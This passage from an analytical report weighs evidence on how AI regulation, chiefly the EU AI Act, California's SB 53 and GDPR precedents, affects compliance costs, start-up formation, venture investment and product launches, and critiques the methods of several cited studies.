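The App Association (ACT), a trade group for small technology companies, asked instead about effects that had already occurred. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed a product, compared with 44 percent of small American ones. A third of the European developers had removed or weakened features to comply with rules. TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a later ACT survey, from February 2026, in which 58 percent of developers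 in the EU and UK reported delayed launches. Average losses were between €94,000 and €322,000 per firm a year.

ACT usefully asked about delay, which the official estimates leave out. But its president was calling for Europe to "take a pause" when the first survey came out, and companies that want lighter rules have a reason to blame regulation for a late product. The EU's high-risk duties hadn't started at the time of either survey, so the companies can't have been describing the cost of full compliance with them. They may have had privacy law in mind, or early preparations for the AI Act.

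In the United States, 44 percent of small firms report delays even though there is no federal AI law, so much of the European figure probably has causes other than the AI Act. The 16-point gap between the two may reflect a real European disadvantage, but the figures don't show how much of it is due to the AI Act and how much to other rules that European firms have to follow.

### Asking language models for the price

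Will Rinehart, who made the RAISE estimate, works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets. AEI published both of his articles. He has several language models read a bill, act as a company's compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply.

Rinehart made the fullest use of AI models to estimate compliance costs on AB 1018, a broad California bill about automated decisions. The estimates for one company over ten years ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13-fold difference. Grok's estimates put the heavier burden on deployers, while those from the other three models put it on developers. When Rinehart multiplied the costs by the number of businesses that might be covered, the total for California could exceed a trillion dollars even if only 5 percent of them had to comply. He acknowledges that this total is sure to be too high.

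Rinehart's March article compared the method's estimates with official forecasts. California officials expected a privacy risk assessment to take 120 hours in the first year, while Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. Rinehart suspects that officials consistently underestimate costs. He may well be right, but he would need records of what companies actually spent to show whether the officials or the chatbots were wrong. Without those records, his results mainly show how differently a vague bill can be read.

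The same article on AB 1018 includes better evidence, from public bodies that knew which systems they used. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterwards. State agencies together expected costs that could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year. These are also forecasts, and an agency may exaggerate to avoid extra work or get a larger budget. But they include the cost to deployers, which estimates for developers leave out. Under a broad law, a large deployer with many systems may pay more than the companies that sold them.

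### Costs for firms that build on other models

A developer can pass its compliance costs on to customers by raising prices, but under frontier rules this should hardly affect them. If 10,000 business customers equally shared the €1.41 million that The Future Society estimates, each would pay €141.

Missing information is likely to cost builders more. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) found broad support for the Act among the companies interviewed, but firms working on high-risk systems had trouble getting the information they needed to comply, particularly when they built on open-source models. The Act's open-source exemption saves the model's developer some paperwork, but a firm building on the model has to find out for itself how the model behaves. If 100 firms build on the same model, each may have to run the same tests.

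Renda and colleagues similarly thought it would be cheaper for the supplier of an AI component to have it certified once than for each buyer to do so separately. They were less sure what should happen if a buyer retrained the component on its own data, since an assessor would then probably have to examine both the supplier's data and the buyer's.

Many AI developers will avoid most of these costs. The appliedAI Institute for Europe classed only 12 percent of 111 German generative AI start-ups as high-risk, while 59 percent had transparency duties.

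### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

Much compliance work consists of reading, writing and running tests on a computer, which AI systems increasingly do well. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) expects AI to take over much of this work, including testing models for weaknesses, keeping up with changes in the law, training employees, and preparing transparency reports. O'Keefe and Frazier agree on this although they place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI.

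Small firms could gain the most from automation, because it would reduce the fixed cost of compliance, which takes up a larger share of their revenue. If AI tools cut the CV firm's fixed cost from €150,000 to €50,000, its total compliance cost in the example would fall from 8.5 to 3.5 percent of revenue.

Some costs will be harder to reduce. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that software can't physically guard a data centre, and they expect more of the cost to remain than some other optimists do. In the German start-up study, even with a language model and legal experts, the researchers couldn't classify 69 of 628 companies, because public descriptions lacked the necessary details or the answer depended on how customers would use the product. A firm's own tool would have better information about the product, but it still couldn't determine how a regulator will interpret "acceptable" risk.

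O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that would bring a law into force only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. Someone would have to decide when AI could do this, and companies that wanted more time would have reason to dispute the decision.

Waiting for AI to make compliance cheaper makes more sense for the paperwork in a risk-tiered law than for a frontier law. A bias report on a CV-screening tool may cost far less in three years. Rejected applicants would lose protection in the meantime, but the tool wouldn't necessarily become more dangerous. With frontier models, the progress that makes compliance cheaper also makes the models more capable. If a legislature waited for AI to automate the safety tests, the models could become dangerous before the tests were required.

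## What studies find about investment and start-ups

To find out whether a law drives founders and investors elsewhere, economists look at what firms and investors did after it took effect. Estimates of compliance costs can't show this, because a start-up facing a €150,000 bill may pay it if it expects a large European market, or its investor may back a rival in Texas instead. Many economists use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

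Suppose the EU announces an AI law. The number of new AI companies then rises from 1,000 to 1,100 a year in the EU, and from 2,000 to 2,600 in the US. That is growth of 10 percent and 30 percent, so:

estimated effect = 10 − 30 = −20 percentage points

The number of new companies in Europe rose by 10 percent, but under this method that counts as a relative fall of 20 points. This estimate of the law's effect is correct only if the number would have risen by 30 percent without the law, an assumption called *parallel trends*. Nobody can check this assumption directly. If the number would have risen by only 15 percent anyway, because European founders had less money, the law's real effect was −5 points and the estimate is four times the real effect.

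Founders who move also distort the comparison. If 50 people start their companies in Boston instead of Berlin, the EU count falls by 50 and the US count rises by 50, so the gap widens by 100. The comparison can also understate the effect, because American start-ups that sell in Europe must follow EU law and may slow down too.

The EU's AI Act is especially hard to study. Its high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so researchers have mostly measured reactions to the Commission's April 2021 proposal. Those reactions matter because an investor who buys into a company in 2022 cares about the rules it will face in 2028. But legislators later changed the proposal, and the two years after its publication also brought much higher interest rates, the war in Ukraine and ChatGPT, whose effects are hard to separate from the proposal's.

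### AI companies after the announcement

The most direct evidence about founders comes from a student thesis that used records from 2005 to 2023 on more than 55,000 AI start-ups in Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies. After April 2021, the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the US. The result held up in several checks, including a comparison with the rest of the world. The same data showed only a slight, temporary effect from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

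The main doubt is whether the US and the EU would have followed parallel trends without the EU law. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the period after the announcement, and start-up formation then rose by 20 percent in the industries most exposed to generative AI, relative to the least exposed. If American founders were better placed to join that boom, the US would have pulled ahead anyway. Databases of this kind may also add young companies only once they raise money, which would undercount recent start-ups more in places where founders wait longer for their first investment.

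If the fall is real, it reflects uncertainty and expected costs, since no firm had any duties yet. That would support finishing the guidelines and standards early at least as much as dropping the duties.

A study of medical AI found no such fall. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture funding before and after the Act was announced, over six years in total. It found no sustained, statistically significant change, except in data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

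Makers of medical devices are probably the firms least likely to be deterred by the Act. Many already have a quality management system and deal with outside assessors, because device law requires both. A new device also takes years to develop, so an approval in 2022 often reflects a decision made before the announcement. The result therefore doesn't show that the Act is harmless to a ten-person firm that sells CV software and has neither a quality system nor an assessor.

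A finding of no change is also weak evidence if the study could not have detected one. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, show how easily this happens with European data. They tested whether employment grew more slowly in countries where AI hiring was growing faster than other hiring. They had figures for at least 24 countries, but two or three countries provided most of the signal, so the data held only as much statistical information as about 2.3 independent countries. They could reliably have detected only an effect of at least 2.13 percentage points, and their estimate was 0.47.

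Their hiring figures also show that the Act's apparent effect depends on the years chosen. In the median European country, hiring of people with AI skills grew more slowly than hiring in general from 2021 to 2023, but faster in 2024 and 2025, when the Act became law and its first duties applied. Neither period is strong evidence of the Act's effect, because hiring of all kinds cooled in 2022 and 2023.

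### Adoption in France and the United Kingdom

An AI law might discourage businesses from buying start-ups' products even if it doesn't deter founders. *AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University, compared AI adoption by firms in France, which is subject to the EU AI Act, with adoption in the UK, which had no AI law. It estimated that the Act lowered French adoption by 35 percentage points.

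This estimate should be given almost no weight. The UK's statistics office, which Ion also cites, found that only 15 percent of British businesses were using AI in September 2024, so a 35-point effect would be more than twice the British adoption rate. Ion's adoption data came instead from a dataset that a junior data analyst had compiled from various reports and posted on Kaggle, a data-sharing website.

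The estimate is also statistically weak. Its p-value is 0.089, which misses the usual 5 percent standard for significance. Before Ion added controls such as digital infrastructure, the estimate was positive, meaning that French adoption appeared to have risen relative to British adoption. With only a handful of observations, this change of sign suggests that the result reflects the choice of model more than anything that happened in France. The thesis also treats 2024 as the year the policy took effect, although the Act's earliest rules, including its bans, did not apply until February 2025.

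Ion acknowledges several of these problems, including the small sample and the short time since the law, but the 35-point figure could still be cited without those warnings.

### Europe's gap in research and capital

Europe's technology industry was behind America's long before anyone proposed an AI law, so it is hard to tell how much any one law added to the gap. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in the London School of Economics discussion paper *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to try to measure how much each of several causes explains why the EU spends a smaller share of its GDP on research and development than the US.

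| Factor | Share of the gap explained | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% | 42.6 to 59.4 |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% | 39.5 to 56.5 |
| Public research spending | 34% | 26.1 to 41.9 |
| Less venture capital | 12% | 5.8 to 18.2 |
| Less integrated market | 8% | 2.1 to 13.9 |
| Stricter regulation | 1.7% | −4.0 to 9.7 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the factors overlap. In 2023 the gap was 1.40 percentage points of GDP, so regulation's part of it would be:

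0.017 × 1.40 = 0.02 percentage points

Even at the top of the interval, regulation would account for only about 0.14 points.

This is useful evidence against the idea that heavy regulation is the main reason Europe lags. But it can't settle anything about the AI Act, because the data end before the Act became law and the measure of regulation is an OECD index of general product-market rules. The method may also understate regulation's effect, because if strict rules make investors cautious or push high-tech firms abroad, the damage would appear in the table under venture capital or industry mix.

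Tomić and Dragičević also claim that the Act coincided with faster innovation. European AI patent applications in 2021 were 98 percent above their 2016 to 2020 average, compared with 79 percent in the US. But the Act was proposed in April 2021, and much of the research behind that year's applications must have started earlier. The Act passed three years later, so this single year of data can't show how inventors responded to it.

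Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of the US, UK, South Korea and Switzerland that had tracked Europe's AI patents closely before 2021. The real EU then did better than the synthetic one by 3.8 percentage points. To see whether this could be chance, they repeated the test on each of 11 other countries as if it had proposed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh out of 12, so it could easily be due to chance. They accept that the period is too short to support strong claims here.

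The EU paired the AI Act with large spending programmes, including €43 billion for computer chips. Even a clear rise in patents could therefore have come from the subsidies rather than the Act.

Their test of the "brain drain" is less convincing. They counted AI patents by where the inventor lives and where the applicant is based, and found more patents with American inventors and European applicants than the reverse. But a researcher who has moved from Paris to San Francisco counts as an American inventor, so the method misses the emigrants who worry critics of European regulation.

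Other sources also support the diagnosis about capital. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged about 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the US. American venture funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones since 2013. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) recommends a stronger capital base and more investment by established companies. The Commission has an obvious reason to look for causes other than EU law, but the Act can't have caused a capital shortage that existed before it.

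### The GDPR and American investors

The GDPR is the nearest precedent with several years of data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Like the AI Act, it is a broad law that applies to foreign firms serving Europeans and allows fines based on worldwide turnover.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, studied how it affected venture capital between 2014 and 2019. They used a *triple difference*, which adds a second comparison to the usual one. Suppose the number of investment rounds with only American investors changed as follows:

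| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, data-heavy industries | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Europe, other industries | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| US, data-heavy industries | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| US, other industries | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In Europe the data-heavy industries did worse than the others by 20, and in the US by 5. The triple difference is therefore:

−20 − (−5) = −15

This calculation would cancel out the effects of a recession that hit all European industries equally or a worldwide slump in data-heavy businesses. That makes the design much better than a plain comparison of Europe with the US.

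In Europe's data-heavy industries, investment rounds that involved American investors and no EU investors fell by an estimated 19.2 percent in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or invest alone. The 19.2 percent figure covers only that kind of round, so it doesn't measure the change in European start-ups' total funding.

An earlier version of the paper, which NBER summarised, analysed 97,717 deals and found that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. Deals by European investors did not fall significantly. Groups that included both American and European investors became much more common, mostly with the Americans in a supporting role. Some Americans apparently still wanted to invest, but with a local partner who understood the rules.

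Companies raising money for the first time lost more investment than those that investors already knew. The pullback eased over time, which suggests unfamiliarity caused part of it. Still, the earlier version put the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year, a serious amount for a region short of capital.

### Profits and apps under the GDPR

The most quoted figure about the GDPR is that it cut the profits of exposed companies by 8 percent on average. It comes from a 2022 working paper, summarized in VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, that compared companies in 61 countries by how much their industries sold to the EU, before and after 2018. Sales fell by 2 percent on average. The fall in profits was twice as large for small IT companies, while big technology companies showed no significant loss.

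The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), reports that technology firms' profits fell by only 2.1 percent and their sales did not fall. The effect faded a year after enforcement began. The 8 percent and 2.1 percent figures describe different groups of firms, but the working paper's estimate for small IT companies was about 16 percent, so the revision clearly weakened the result. Ion still gives the 8 percent figure, although her bibliography lists the 2024 version.

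Frey and Presidente used data on 276,638 companies that hold patents, in 31 countries. They left out EU companies because they could not separate the GDPR's effects from those of other shocks to Europe's economy, so the estimate doesn't cover the firms that the GDPR affects most. The database also overrepresents large, old and productive firms, which may hide some of the harm to start-ups. Frey and Presidente don't claim that the link is necessarily causal. They found, as in 2022, that smaller companies carried most of the burden, which is consistent with fixed compliance costs taking a larger share of a small company's revenue.

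The largest estimates are for apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 percent.

According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), the apps that left had a combined market share of about 3.3 percent, so most users would hardly have noticed. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because the number of new apps that became successful also fell, by about 40 percent. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a stricter law would discourage only the weak ones. Evidently they could not, so they gave up on good ideas along with bad ones.

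The app study lacks a proper comparison group. The GDPR covers any app that processes Europeans' data, wherever its developer is, so it potentially affected almost every app in the store. The estimates rest mainly on what changed around May 2018. If Google had tightened its own store rules in the same months, the data would look much the same.

Janßen and colleagues partly answer this with a survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The answers are evidence that the requirements reduced the number of apps, though apparently by less than the store data suggest. The survey could reach only developers who were still in business, so it probably understates the losses.

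Johnson (2023) reviewed this research in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and concluded that most, but not all, studies found harm to firms. Johnson also found some measurable improvements in privacy. For example, the share of new apps asking for sensitive data, weighted by use, fell from 57 to 47 percent after the law, although part of that decline continued an earlier trend. Studies of profits and investment don't measure such benefits, so they can't show whether the law did more good than harm.

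### How much carries over to AI rules

Like the GDPR, the AI Act's high-risk rules have large fixed costs, so they probably also burden small firms more heavily. As with apps, nobody knows in advance which new medical or hiring tools will be good, so a law that halves the number of attempts will probably prevent some successes, even if most of the lost products would have failed.

American investors are also likely to react the same way again. A San Francisco fund considering an investment in the CV firm has to judge whether the firm's tool is high-risk and whether a regulator will accept its bias tests, and it may find this harder than an investor in Berlin would.

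But the GDPR also restricted a source of income by making it harder for app developers to use personal data for targeted advertising. In the German survey, 38 percent of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. The high-risk rules impose no comparable restriction. They require the CV firm to check and document its tool, but the firm can sell it to the same customers at the same price.

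Coverage differs too. Almost every firm with European customers handles personal data, while most AI systems fall outside the high-risk tier. In the German start-up study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, about a quarter of companies had a high-risk use. If those companies lost 20 percent of their investment and the rest lost nothing, the fall across all of them, assuming they raise similar amounts, would be:

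0.25 × 20 percent = 5 percent

A study of all AI start-ups could easily miss a change of that size, even though it would be painful for the companies affected. Researchers would learn more by comparing high-risk start-ups with other AI start-ups in the same country, much as Jin and colleagues compared industries.

The AI Act's effect could last longer than the GDPR's because of its timing. The GDPR's text stayed the same between adoption and enforcement, so firms had two years to prepare for known rules. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties once, and the standards for them are unfinished. If uncertainty caused much of the early reaction, the delay may have prolonged that reaction while also postponing compliance costs.

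*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that regulation would have a larger effect if it covered research as well as products, because laboratories and their staff might then leave the EU. The high-risk rules avoid most of this risk by exempting research and development before a product goes on sale. The risk is greater with the duties for the most capable models, which start during development. The GDPR evidence is little help in judging that risk, because it comes from thousands of ordinary companies, while the systemic-risk rules for models cover only a few developers.

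### Products that Europe gets late

A company can also stay in Europe but keep a product off the market there. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted that some firms would develop first for other markets and only later pay the extra cost of entering the EU. Counts of start-ups would not show this loss, because it falls on customers.

Companies often blame EU rules for delaying or restricting AI, but these cases are hard to interpret. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. That year Meta kept a model that handles both images and text out of Europe in a dispute over training on Europeans' personal data. Tomić and Dragičević mention that Elon Musk has repeatedly named the GDPR as the reason his platform X restricts the use of European data to train AI. People often cite these complaints against the AI Act, although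 none was mainly about its risk tiers.

The reason a company gives for withholding a product from the EU isn't always the whole reason. A company in a dispute with a regulator gains from telling customers that the regulator is keeping a product from them. The company may also have held back a feature because it wasn't ready in enough languages. A list of withheld products is therefore better evidence that EU digital law as a whole causes delays than that any one statute does.

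The industry survey that Jones reported supports the same conclusion. Sixty percent of the European developers had not removed or weakened any features, and those who had did so mostly because of requirements on data handling and safety checks. Data-handling rules come largely from privacy law, and a frontier-only AI law would leave them in place.

### Can regulation attract investment?

Supporters of regulation argue that clear rules can increase sales and investment. An employer who fears a discrimination claim may prefer to buy a hiring tool that its maker has checked for bias, and an investor may prefer a market where the rules are settled. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and most of that evidence comes from outside AI.

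The best example of regulation attracting investment is the EU's regulation of crypto-assets. A comparison of European cryptocurrency start-ups with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025 found that the regulation raised venture funding by 7 to 9 percent a quarter. Late-stage investment rose by 14 to 17 percent, while early-stage funding showed no significant change. Cryptocurrency investors had particular reason to want legal clarity after years of doubt about which products were lawful. The AI Act has less doubt to remove, since products such as CV-screening tools were already legal. The crypto-asset results also give little reason to expect gains for new AI companies, because the extra funding went to established firms.

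Evidence from share prices is weaker. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts financial news into topics and tests which of them move with American stock returns. The only AI-risk topic with a consistent link combines AI regulation with elections and online platforms, and coverage of it peaked at several points, including the passage of the EU's AI Act. Some stocks tended to do well when this kind of news increased, possibly because clearer policy reduced uncertainty about costs. Because the topic covers more than regulation, the result can't show what investors thought of the Act itself.

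Regulation also creates demand for ways to comply with it. Frey and Presidente found that technology firms filed more patents in GDPR-related fields after 2018, and the AI Act may similarly help companies that sell bias tests or monitoring software. These inventions are useful, but some exist only because of the law, so they should not all be counted as a gain.

Patent counts can also mislead because the comparison depends on which patents are included. European patents in privacy technology grew by 23 percent around the time of the GDPR, and American ones by 47 percent. Among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, Tomić and Dragičević found European growth of 71 percent and American growth of 44 percent. They interpret this as a shift towards better inventions, but it might just mean that European researchers increasingly worked with people in other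 countries. Their comparison with a synthetic EU found a statistically insignificant fall of 4.6 percentage points in the share of privacy patents.

No good study seems to exist on whether legal protection leads people or businesses to use more AI. Ion's thesis links better national scores for governance and ethics to higher AI adoption, but that estimate comes from the same unreliable data as the 35-point fall. Supporters of the AI Act who say greater trust will offset its costs are making a forecast, as are critics who predict an exodus.

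### California after SB 53

Nobody appears to have published a causal study of how a frontier AI law affects investment. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws do not apply yet. Venture funding in California reached a record in 2026, so there is no visible sign of the investor flight that opponents of SB 1047 feared.

Growth in investment doesn't show that SB 53 was harmless, because investment might have grown even faster without it. A handful of companies also dominate the total. Bertamini and colleagues report that very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. If one laboratory raised $60 billion in a year, that would more than offset, in the total, the loss of 1,000 start-ups that would have raised $5 million each, or $5 billion together.

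Comparing start-ups in California and Texas would avoid the problem of giant deals, but it would show little about the effects of SB 53, because the law's main duties fall only on very large developers. There is little reason to expect a new company to leave California because of it. A founder might worry about stricter rules in the future, such as the audits and shutdown powers that Newsom's advisers recommend. A study could look for signs of that worry in early-stage funding, but it would then be measuring expectations about future laws, as the European studies did.

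A study of only the covered developers would include too few companies, perhaps just the two that CSIS expects the state laws to cover. One company's decision to build a data centre in another state could determine the result, and that decision might have more to do with cheap electricity than with a duty to publish a safety framework. Researchers may never get a reliable estimate of SB 53's effect on investment, however many years of data they collect.
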